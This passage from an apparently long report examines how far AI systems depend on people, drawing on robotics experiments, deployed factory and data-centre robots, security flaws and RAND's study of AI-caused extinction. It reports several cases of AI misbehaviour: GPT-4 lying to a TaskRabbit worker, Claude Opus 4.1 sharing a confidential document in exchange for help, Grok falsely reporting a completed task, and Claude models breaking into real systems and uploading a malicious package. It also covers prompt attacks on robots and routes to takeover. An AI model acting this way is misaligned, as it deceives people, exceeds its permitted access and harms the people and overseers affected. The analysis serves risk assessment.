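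Claude Opus 4.1, the model in that experiment, couldn't do the job alone because it got stuck on the connection. Ten months later, in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, in three trials. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands, but gave no other help. Opus 4.7 took just under ten minutes on the four tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it.

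These times measure how fast the model could write software for the robot. Moving the robot well was harder. Opus 4.7 could walk the robot dog behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but it controlled the ball badly. People had learned to nudge the ball back to the start with a hand controller after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of the task. According to Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic had made no special effort to make its models better at robotics, and the gains came from general progress.

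For a risk assessment, Opus 4.7's quick connection to the robot dog matters more than its handling of the ball. An AI agent that broke into a plant's network would face a similar task, since it would have to work out how to send commands to equipment it had never used. The robot dog was an easier case than most plant equipment, though, because it is a popular product with plenty of information about it online.

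### Where general models get lost

A robot also needs common sense about places and people. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested this for Andon Labs, a company that tries out AI models in real-world jobs. The task was to deliver butter using a small wheeled robot with a camera and no arms. Because the robot couldn't grasp anything, success depended on the model's decisions, such as where to drive and when to send a message.

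The researchers ran the full delivery and five smaller tasks, including identifying which package held the butter. Each of six models attempted each task five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of its 30 runs, or 40%. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 11, and a difference of one run is little evidence that Gemini is better. Three people who steered the same robot through a web page, without knowing the building or the tasks beforehand, averaged 95%. In the full delivery, the researchers would answer up to ten questions from a person or a model.

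No model detected that the customer had left the spot marked on the map. When the task was to wait until someone had taken the butter, Grok 4 reported that it had arrived and headed back to its charger six seconds later. In other tests, a model drove the robot towards a staircase to photograph it as a warning, and the robot went over the edge. Google DeepMind had trained Gemini ER 1.5 for physical reasoning, but this didn't help much, and the model scored 27%.

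Sharrock and colleagues also tested a pressure that only a machine with a body can face. They let the battery run low, made the model believe its charger was broken, and offered to fix the charger if the model shared a picture of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, although it may not have understood that the document was confidential.

Those models are now more than a year old. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on several robot bodies, mostly in simulation, and varied how directly the models controlled each body. When a model had to choose every movement of a simulated arm, it completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. No model got a collapsed humanoid robot to stand back up.

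Even these results overstate the models' ability in one respect, because the researchers paused the simulation of legged robots while the model worked out its next command. A real legged robot would need about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The delay matters less for a stationary arm, which doesn't need constant commands to stay balanced.

The models struggled partly because they had trouble telling where things were. Berman and colleagues gave them a cursor they could place on the camera image to learn what object was there and how far away it was. On ten tasks, this raised the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, from 6% to 32%. A compass reading similarly helped with walking.

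The researchers also asked models to walk a real robot dog once round the office corridors using only its camera. Every model failed, whatever extra help it had. Some passed a turning without noticing it, or reported they were well inside a corridor they had not entered. In another exercise, a model concluded that a bin was safely to the left, walked the dog into it and dragged the bin along for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast mistook a reflection in a glass door for its target and charged at the glass. The researchers could run only a few of these real-world trials, so the results are better evidence of how models fail than of how often they fail.

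Models did far better when they could direct a controller that could already move the robot. Berman and colleagues paired each model with MolmoAct, a model trained to move robot arms. On familiar tasks, MolmoAct did better alone, because the general models kept overriding its correct actions. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete alone, several general models sometimes managed to correct it, Mythos Preview most often. Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a general model by itself will understate what it can do with a good controller. Such controllers are also becoming easier to get. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops robot models, began offering its latest ones online for customers to run on their own robots.

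### Models trained to move robots

Kadam and Parsa surveyed π0 and π0.5, two models made by Physical Intelligence. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that learns from recordings of clumsy attempts as well as good ones. Normally, a model trained on clumsy attempts copies them. To prevent this, Ai and colleagues label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its instructions specify a fast attempt with a score of 5 and no mistakes, which steers the model towards the best attempts in its training data.

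In a laundry-folding test, the version trained with labelled recordings kept improving as the researchers added lower-quality recordings, while a version trained without labels could get worse. This helps robots learn by trial and error, because they can train on their own failed attempts and need fewer demonstrations from people.

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, it succeeds 60–80% of the time. Ai and colleagues admit that they cannot always tell which tasks are new, because the training data is so large that something similar may be in it.

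The best comparison with people involved folding a shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms. The model had not been trained on any recordings of those arms folding laundry. Ten skilled operators, who had each spent an average of 375 hours steering robots, were also using those arms for this task for the first time. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. The model changed its technique to grip the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the smaller training robots had often tilted the gripper. People folding the shirt by hand would do much better, so the scores also reflect how awkward the arms were to use.

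Longer tasks still required coaching. π0.7 could not load a sweet potato into an air fryer from a single instruction, because the job has several stages and can take up to five minutes. It succeeded when a person gave it one step at a time, such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used records of this coaching to train a second model to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well with this model as with the person. Nobody had to steer its arms at any point. Coaching is an easy way to pass on a skill, but it works best for skills that people can put into words. An engineer could talk a robot through a standard repair, but much of the tacit knowledge in a chip factory would be harder to teach.

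Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* claims that the company's July 2026 model can perform tasks it has not trained on, but gives no success rates for them. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the robot unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time, but tied a rubbish bag only 44% of the time and sealed a ziplock bag 40%. It also paused to work out movements that people make without thinking. However, developers can adapt the smallest Gemini Robotics 2 model to a new robot body within hours, using fewer than 200 examples.

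*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) collects results from many other developers up to February 2026. The table combines some of those results with the Gemini figures from The Next Web. Developers measured most of these rates on their own robots, using tasks they chose.

| Task | Developer | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | DYNA Robotics | 99.4% | about 60% |
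| Sorting packages for an hour | Figure | about 95% | about a quarter |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence | 95% | about a fifth on simple items |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Google DeepMind | 92% | slower, no figure |
| Threading laces through a shoe | ByteDance | 83% | about a fifth |
| Folding harder items, such as jeans | Physical Intelligence | 75% | a tenth or less |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Google DeepMind | 44% | slower, no figure |
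| Sealing a ziplock bag | Google DeepMind | 40% | slower, no figure |

The napkin robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help. At its success rate, about five of those folds would have been bad. Physical Intelligence has also published a run in which a robot packed real customer orders for a full shift at "96.4% autonomy". If that is a share of working time, people helped for about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Robots can largely make up for low speed by working longer hours. A robot that works at a third of human speed for 20 hours does almost as much as a person in a seven-hour day.

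In all the best long runs, the robot repeats one simple job. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. They found no robot that had tried to connect the cables inside a PC case, where there is little room and a poor view. The closest attempt at assembling IKEA furniture used a single type of plank, and a person put in all the screws.

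### Whether robots need a sense of touch

One explanation for these difficulties is that robots can barely feel what they are holding. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues this in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). A human hand has thousands of touch receptors, and people depend on them far more than they realise. Someone with numbed fingertips can still see a match, but takes several times as long to pick it up and light it.

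Brooks argues that robots' hands have nothing like the sensors in human skin, and that their training data contains no record of touch. A video of someone opening a jar shows where the fingers went, but not how hard they pressed or when the lid began to slip. If touch is what makes people dexterous, robots won't learn dexterity from any number of videos. Better hands would not be enough, since developers would still have to record a huge amount of touch data, and they have much less experience recording touch than speech or pictures.

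Lee finds Brooks's argument about touch persuasive. In his debate with Cotra, he points out that a robot has to apply exactly the right force to pick something up without crushing it. The moderator, Clara Collier, mentions one reply to Brooks. A self-driving car's camera is worse than a human eye, but developers make up for it with laser and radar sensors, and they might make up for poor touch with other sensors too.

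Binder thinks a sufficiently capable AI could do most jobs with existing robot hands. Some amputees farm, weld and do many other kinds of manual work with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers that open and close with a cable and no sense of touch. Robot hands are already better than that. Binder adds that production needs dexterity largely because people designed it around human hands, and that machines could do the work in other ways.

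The hook is good evidence that skilled work doesn't require fingertips full of sensors, but weaker evidence about how a robot would learn that work. Someone with a hook has a lifetime's experience of how objects behave, can feel the cable pull against the shoulder, and often has a second hand. Binder's example therefore doesn't refute Brooks's point about training data. Both could be right, because Brooks is criticising today's training methods, while Binder assumes a future AI that learns as well as a person does.

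Experiments suggest that Brooks underestimates what robots can do with cameras. π0.7 folded shirts as well as skilled operators using the same arms, even though it has two-jawed grippers and receives only camera images, instructions and the positions of its joints. It may infer a little about contact from the joint positions, because a gripper that stops before fully closing must be holding something.

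The roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges for robots and expected them to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, using a robot that relied on cameras. One challenge was to turn a key in a lock, which Holson had thought especially hard without any sense of force. But Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on these challenges at only about 52%, and the company had collected new recordings for each one, usually under nine hours. So a robot may be able to do such a task without touch, but it could still need touch to do it reliably.

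Comparing a model with people steering the same robot can show whether the robot's body or its controller limits performance. In Butter-Bench, people scored 95% and the best model scored 40% with the same robot, so the model was clearly the problem. In the shirt experiment, human operators did no better than the model, which suggests that the arms or a lack of practice held both back. Cotra thinks poor control is a bigger problem for today's robots than poor bodies. If she is right, a better model could quickly make many existing robots more useful, whereas better hands would have to be manufactured.

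Binder proposes redesigning the work, which would be easiest in new factories. An AI trying to survive without people would first have to maintain existing machines, which have small screws, stiff latches and cables behind panels. The dispute about hands therefore matters more for how soon AI could run the existing grid than for how fast a purpose-built robot economy could grow.

### Machines that copy, extend or repair themselves

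An AI system that used robots would also need a way to replace them. In the 1940s John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. The machine needs a complete plan of itself, which seems to require the plan to include a copy of itself. Von Neumann solved this by using the plan twice. One part of the machine follows the plan to build a new machine. Another part copies the plan without interpreting it and puts the copy inside the new machine. Living cells use DNA in much the same way.

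Von Neumann proved that a machine could in principle build a copy of itself, but he did not build one. His imagined machine also found its basic parts ready-made in its surroundings, so it never had to mine ore or refine metal.

In the summer of 1980, participants in a NASA study tried to work out those steps for a factory on the Moon. Their report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), describes a "seed" of about 100 tonnes that would dig up lunar soil, extract useful materials, cast parts from metal and molten rock, and build a second factory within about a year. Computer chips would be the hardest parts to make. The designers sketched a chip-making unit but also suggested sending chips from Earth.

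Even a small share of imported parts would make such a factory dependent on its suppliers. If the factories doubled every year, one seed would become 1,024 factories in ten years. Suppose 5% of each factory's mass had to come from Earth. Building 512 new factories on the Moon in the tenth year would then require about 2,560 tonnes of imports, and growth would stop if the shipments stopped.

Real machines have done far less. In *Robot metabolism* (2025), Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University describe robots made of identical bars that lengthen, shorten and join end to end with magnets. Separate bars crawled together, formed flat shapes and folded into a three-dimensional robot. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it over 66% faster downhill. The robots can also take bars from other robots, which is why the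 researchers call the process metabolism.

People made every bar, including its motor, battery, electronics and magnets, so the robots could rearrange these parts but couldn't manufacture any of them. The experiment demonstrates assembly and simple repair. It works because the researchers designed all the parts to fit one another, whereas an ordinary robot with a broken gearbox has no matching replacement nearby.

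Robots can also keep working when damaged. According to Rivière and Denain, the company Skild AI has a model that adapts when a robot loses a limb or one of its motors jams. This would keep a damaged robot useful for longer but wouldn't repair it. Lee points out that a cut finger heals by itself, and that no one knows how to make steel and plastic do the same. He also thinks a robot wouldn't be worth having if it had to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor. An AI would therefore need either very durable robots or other robots that could repair them, along with a supply of parts.

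### AI systems that run laboratory experiments

Some AI systems already improve a technology by physical trial and error. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in which the model GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make a protein. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the working contents of cells in a test tube instead of living cells. The mixture has many ingredients, and small changes in the recipe can make a large difference.

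GPT-5 chose recipes for making a protein, and software checked that Ginkgo's automated laboratory could carry them out. Machines then mixed the ingredients and measured how much protein each recipe made, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes. The best one cut the cost of producing the protein by 40% compared with the best result human scientists had previously achieved. People still prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the equipment.

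GPT-5 improved a physical process without controlling a humanoid or having a sense of touch. But the problem suited the method unusually well. Each test was tiny, thousands could run at once, and a machine could measure the result. A bad recipe wasted only a drop of liquid. The experiment also involved one protein and a process that people had already developed, so GPT-5 only had to improve an existing recipe, not get a new kind of factory working.

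Robots can practise in a similar way. Physical Intelligence reported in March 2026 that it could make its robots faster at precise tasks with a few hours of practice data. A robot inserting a plug can try again within seconds. In chipmaking, by contrast, a wafer goes through hundreds of steps over weeks or months before anyone can fully test the finished chips, and any step may cause a fault. An AI could run many wafers at once and measure them during production, as engineers do now, but it could not get 36,000 results as cheaply as GPT-5 did.

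### What this means for mines, power stations and chip factories

The experiments are most relevant to work where small errors don't matter. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. Much of a mine's work is driving, digging and carrying, which can tolerate small errors, but a mechanic replacing a hydraulic hose on the digger has to be more precise.

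A power station's operators spend much of their time reading instruments and adjusting equipment from a control room, work for which an AI would need no hands. Project Fetch suggests that models could connect to such equipment quickly, but not that they could run it safely. Repairs are more like the tasks with PC cables and IKEA furniture. They vary widely, and each involves a sequence of steps. If a repair has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete only about 36% of repairs without a mistake. If it can notice each mistake and try that step once more, it will complete about 95%. This assumes the first mistake does no damage, which is often untrue when repairing equipment such as a high-voltage transformer.

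Noticing mistakes may therefore matter more than moving precisely. The experimental results are mixed. Berman and colleagues found that newer general models were better at recognising when a controller was failing, but the same generation of models could lose track of which corridor they were in.

In chip factories, machines already move the wafers and carry out most of the production steps. People are there largely to deal with faults and adjust the process, so a robot's ability to fold laundry is very weak evidence of whether an AI could replace them. The Ginkgo experiment is more relevant, because finding good settings for a machine is a similar problem. It gives some support to Cotra's view that AI could learn unwritten know-how by experimenting, at least while people still supply materials and fix the equipment.

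None of these experiments required robots to keep one another running. The napkin robot worked for a day, and people had built and charged everything it used. Lee contrasts prototype robots, which might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, with human bodies, which can work for decades. We would learn more about AI's dependence on people from a test in which robots had to maintain a small workshop for a year, using only the spare parts they started with, than from more demonstrations of shirt folding.

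## What deployed robots and automated sites show

Several companies have put robots to work on the equipment that AI systems depend on. So far these robots do only a few jobs, mostly more slowly than people do, and no company has yet left robots to maintain a workplace for a year.

### Who keeps the data centres running

A finished AI data centre needs few people. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis that puts the usual staff at 15 to 300. Meta expects its $50 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana to provide 1,000 permanent jobs, compared with 7,500 during construction. The same analysis estimates one permanent job for every $33 million invested. This rough guide implies about 1,500 jobs at Hyperion, and about 700 at a planned site in Queensland whose developers promise 1,400.

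Many of these workers walk the aisles swapping network cables, restarting servers and reseating parts (taking them out and pushing them back in). Meta is testing robots for all of these jobs, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's interviews with Meta workers. Two robots, each with two arms, have worked on cables in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. One worker estimated that a successful cable robot could take over up to 80% of the workload in some roles.

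The robots are still slower than technicians, and people supervise them. Meta's older inventory robots struggle with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't tell a red indicator light from a green one. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't do the intensive cabling that Nvidia's GB300 servers need. *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (Bai, 2026) reports that robots in earlier industry trials sometimes crushed servers while attempting simple jobs. Microsoft has tried a more careful method in the laboratory, in which one robot arm moves tangled cables aside while a second plugs in the part.

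A much simpler device is already in regular use at some Meta sites. Bai describes it as a kind of finger that presses a power button when an operator triggers it remotely. It has no dexterity, but it saves someone a walk, and an AI agent with access to the controls could use it as easily as a person could.

Some data centre owners want buildings that run without people. Paul Golding of the chipmaker Analog Devices told WIRED that customers increasingly ask about using humanoid robots, because a building without people can be kept hot and dark. Such a building would also be harder for people to enter if they needed to switch something off by hand.

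Counting only the staff of 300 understates AI's dependence on people, because it leaves out everyone who makes the spare parts and supplies the electricity. Meta says it needs more skilled workers, and it has started programmes to train thousands of electricians, mechanics and plumbers a year. Robots that did all the work in the aisles would therefore replace only a small part of the workforce that keeps a data centre running.

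### Robots that assemble AI servers

Instrumental, which sells manufacturing software, describes AI server assembly as largely manual. Each rack holds more than 30 trays of circuit boards and has hundreds of connectors to join. In October 2026, Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer Hon Hai (Foxconn) announced that robots had improved the success rate of some critical steps (Focus Taiwan, *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates*, 2026).

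The robots worked on test trays, which Nvidia uses to check its GB300 systems before shipping them. A robot had to pick up a metal bar that carries power, set it in place and fasten it with 16 screws. Robots also had to push four connectors, with their cables attached, into sockets that leave very little room for error. The table gives the results from ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»*.

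| Step | Success rate | Target | Time taken | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the power bar | over 95% | 99.5% | 160 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Plugging in four connectors | 90–95% | no figure | about 160 seconds | 72 seconds |

Robots would complete roughly 86–90% of trays without a failure if the success rate for connectors covers all four together, but only about 62–77% if it applies to each connector separately. Nvidia doesn't consider the technology ready for mass use, partly because the robots have trouble coordinating with one another while plugging in connectors.

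聯合新聞網's *輝達分享與鴻海最新自動化成果 機器人組裝GB300成功率突破95%* reports that the robots take at most twice as long as a skilled worker, and that a Foxconn subsidiary assembled racks of Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, on a "100% automated" production line. Nvidia redesigned the trays for Vera Rubin to have no internal cables, which helps reconcile the two claims. If that change made full automation possible, engineers succeeded by removing the hardest job instead of teaching a robot to do it, which is what Binder expects to happen throughout a machine economy. The "100% automated" label is weak evidence that the factory could run without people, because it is unclear who loads, tests and repairs the line.

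Humanoids still do little of this work. Foxconn has six factory buildings in Houston that make AI servers for Nvidia, but a manager said its Texas sites had only "more than 10" humanoids, according to Business Standard's *Foxconn working on new tie-up with OpenAI, says no AI bubble* (2026). General-purpose software for ordinary industrial robots may spread faster. Skild AI is supplying a model to control robots on the Houston lines, and The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* reports that it has also agreed to put the model into robots from two large manufacturers. Those manufacturers have already sold hundreds of thousands of machines, so better software could reach many factories without anyone building new robots.

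### Robots that help to make robots

On 12 September 2026, UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou, China, where its humanoids help make more humanoids. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) gives the planned capacity as one robot every ten minutes and more than 10,000 a year. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,700 hours, or 210 eight-hour shifts, so the plan needs only one shift a day. A factory that ran without people could work around the clock. UBTECH may have based the target on expected sales, but people still work at the factory, and the company has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do.

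In January 2026, UBTECH said that its Walker S2 robot was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. The robot can change its own battery in about three minutes, so it doesn't need people for that routine task, but it still can't repair itself.

People do skilled work even in advanced humanoid robot plants, although headlines have called Chinese production "fully automated". At a factory in Foshan, driverless carts move parts between stations. Engineers there adjust the workstations, wire delicate electronics by hand and clamp finished robots into test rigs, according to the industry blog Xpert.Digital. At the American company Figure, just over 80% of robots pass final assembly checks at the first attempt, according to OhmyNews' *휴머노이드 로봇, 하루 1대 생산에서 시간당 1대로... 경쟁 본격화*, so somebody has to find out what went wrong with the rest.

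MixNews reports that over ten months in 2025, Figure 02 humanoids at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, helped build more than 30,000 cars by picking up metal parts and placing them for welding. That trial is much better evidence of endurance than a day of folding napkins, but it concerns one narrow job. A BMW vice-president said in 2026 that humanoids were still slower than people but improving quickly, according to *Robot Humanoid Mulai Masuk Pabrik Mobil, Benarkah Lebih Efisien daripada Manusia?* (2026).

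### Chip factories, power stations and mines

The sites that supply data centres have automated unevenly. Machines already do most of the production steps in chip factories, yet TSMC employed more than 80,000 people at the end of 2024. Its engineers adjust the process, deal with faults, and clean and repair the machines, often alongside specialists from the companies that built them. These people have much of the tacit knowledge that Cotra and Lee argue about.

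The number of workers a power plant needs depends heavily on its type. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an American industry group, puts the staff of a typical nuclear plant at 500 to 800. A solar farm may have nobody on site most of the time, but its owner still sends crews to replace failed equipment. Power lines also need workers, and the United States has more than 100,000 people who install and repair them. An AI system supplied entirely by unstaffed solar farms would still depend on these workers after a storm.

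Mining companies have automated driving more than repair. In the Pilbara region of Western Australia, Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains, which its staff supervise from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Mechanics still service the trucks at the mine, and crews load explosives into the rock. Software alone could in principle do the supervisors' jobs, but servicing the trucks without mechanics would require robots, and without servicing the trucks would eventually stop.

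### Injuries from robots in use

In 1979 a robot arm killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, who was probably the first person killed by a robot. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths over those 26 years, or fewer than two a year, compared with roughly 5,000 American workplace deaths a year from all causes. Most cases involved stationary robots, and many happened during maintenance. The robots were mostly programmed machines that kept moving when a person was in the way, so the deaths show the danger of powerful motors much more than the danger of AI.

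Robots can also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work. Gihleb, Giuntella, Stella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health*, found that US injury rates fell where companies adopted more industrial robots. However, Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after AI-controlled robots arrived.

Amazon's warehouses show how a robot can raise the injury rate without touching anyone. The American investigative newsroom Reveal examined Amazon's internal records for 2016 to 2019 and found that serious injuries were about 50% more common in warehouses with robots. The robots bring shelves to the workers, who no longer have to walk but repeat the same movements much faster. Amazon disputed that robots made the work more dangerous. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found fewer severe injuries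 in Amazon's robotic warehouses but 77% more of the less severe ones. The findings may differ partly because the two studies defined severe injuries differently. Both are consistent with the pace of work causing strain, which a safety test of the robot alone would miss.

Driverless cars have better safety data, because their operators know how far the cars travel. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or a death. The comparison is less informative about deaths alone. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so cars no safer than human drivers might well have had no fatal crashes in 56.7 million miles.

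A low average can also hide new kinds of accident. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then a Waymo competitor. The driverless car also hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Perlo and colleagues list this kind of failure to understand a situation among the causes of accidents with AI-controlled machines, along with badly specified goals, hardware faults and differences between simulated training and the real world.

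So far, deliberate harm has come from people using robots as tools. Perlo and colleagues note that militaries have deployed AI-controlled drones designed to kill, although fully autonomous military robots are not yet in wide use. Civilian cases have been much milder. In 2024, for example, hackers took over several robot vacuums in American homes and shouted racist abuse through the speakers.

The scarcity of recorded injuries from humanoids is weak evidence that they are safe, because few of them yet do everyday work near the public. Injuries involving robots are also hard to find in official records. Layne had to search descriptions of fatal accidents for keywords, which would have missed any description that didn't mention the robot. Minor injuries are even easier to miss, since employers report them themselves.

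### When a whole fleet shares one flaw

A worn gearbox endangers the people near one robot, but a software flaw can affect every robot that runs the same program. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, each with a one in 10,000 chance of failing dangerously on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one robot fails each day, and a repair crew can deal with it. If instead all the robots share one flaw with the same daily chance of causing a failure, all 10,000 fail together, on average about once every 27 years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but no repair crew could cope with 10,000 failures at once.

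Waymo had a mild version of this problem in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights. Its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign, but some first sent requests for remote staff to confirm what the cars had detected. So many requests came from across the city at once that the answers were late, and stationary cars added to the traffic jams, even though no individual car was faulty.

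Sharing software also makes repairs faster. After the accident in San Francisco, Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless cars and corrected the fault with a software update. OhmyNews reports that Figure can send new abilities to its whole fleet at once. An attacker who gained control of such an update system could change the robots' software as quickly as the company's engineers can.

Some security flaws have already affected thousands of robots. In February 2026, The Verge reported that a man trying to control his own DJI robot vacuum had gained access to about 7,000 of the machines in 24 countries. He could have watched through their cameras, listened through their microphones and seen floor plans of people's homes. DJI fixed the main flaws with automatic updates.

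A potentially more serious flaw affected both humanoid and four-legged robots from Unitree. Security researchers revealed in September 2025 that it could give an attacker complete control of a robot and let the attack spread to others nearby. They published the flaw after Unitree stopped answering them. Unitree then announced that it had finished most of the repairs. Nobody is known to have used the flaw to hurt anyone.

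Attackers may be able to exploit a robot without breaking into it. Perlo and colleagues describe research in which commercial robots revealed confidential information in response to simple prompts. They also warn that someone could arrange objects or words in a robot's view so that its model chooses a dangerous action. A conventional security check of the robot's computer might miss such an attack, because the robot would be working as designed.

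The problem is probably larger than the known cases suggest, because outside researchers found both the DJI and the Unitree flaws, and a company that finds a flaw itself may fix it quietly. But a hijacker can do only as much harm as the robot is capable of. Hijacking seven thousand vacuum cleaners mainly threatens people's privacy, whereas hijacking the same number of tool-using humanoids would threaten their lives.

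### Acting on the physical world without a robot

An AI system can also get physical work done by asking someone to do it. In a test before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the model messaged a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit, asking for help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, which makes the case less impressive, but it still shows that a small payment and a simple lie could be enough to get a small task done.

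Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a longer trial, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. The model chose the stock and set the prices, and people from Andon Labs did the physical work when it asked. The shop lost money. The model once told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. The helpers knew they were taking part in an experiment, so their cooperation is weak evidence of whether strangers would help an AI with something suspicious. Ride-hailing apps do already direct millions of strangers in ordinary work, but those drivers can see what they are being asked to do and are paid for it.

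Industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers, let software act on the physical world more directly. The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. People planned both attacks without modern AI, and they needed months of preparation and detailed knowledge of the equipment.

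The Ukrainian companies restored power within about six hours, largely because workers could drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand. A company that had replaced those workers with robots on the same network might have lost both its controls and its means of recovery. Robots could therefore make a cyberattack more damaging even if the attacker never used them.

AI systems have broken into outside computers without being directed to them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence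 that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did.

These intrusions, like the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, are strong evidence that an AI system doesn't need a body to reach far beyond where its developer put it. They are less direct evidence about physical harm, since the models reached computers but did not operate industrial equipment. But a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation has little reason to be careful, and that mistake would matter far more if the computer it entered controlled a chemical plant.

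No AI system in these cases gained a factory, a power station or any other means of making and repairing the machines it runs on. The Claude models ran throughout on computers that people powered and maintained. An AI system that broke into a utility's network might be able to switch off a city's electricity, but that access would not give it anyone to replace a burnt-out transformer.

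## Crisis exercises, scenario studies and expert forecasts

No AI system has tried to wipe out humanity or take over a country, so nobody can measure how such an attempt would go. Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, worked out what an AI would need to cause human extinction. RAND has also had officials and analysts act out the first days of a crisis. Other experts have tried to forecast when AI systems could do without people.

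### Three routes to extinction

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published RAND's extinction study in May 2025. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to refute it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A disaster that killed billions did not count as extinction if a few thousand people survived, because they could eventually revive the species.

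Nuclear war did not meet this standard. Even if an AI somehow launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, it could not hit everyone, because people live in too many places. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

Vermeer and colleagues were less sure about disease. An illness that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, many of them in communities that had isolated themselves. They thought engineered pathogens could probably come closer to killing everyone, but they could not determine whether an AI could manage the rest of the plan. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, reports that the AI would need either human helpers or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. The AI would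 then have to reach the last survivors after the people who ran its power stations had died.

The remaining scenario involved industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Vermeer and colleagues considered this a true extinction threat but found it unclear what AI would contribute to it. Somebody would have to produce the gases on an enormous scale without international monitors noticing.

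Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but not impossible, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need the goal of causing extinction and control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons. It would also have to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it did, and keep running without human maintainers. The team thinks an AI would fail unless it met all four conditions.

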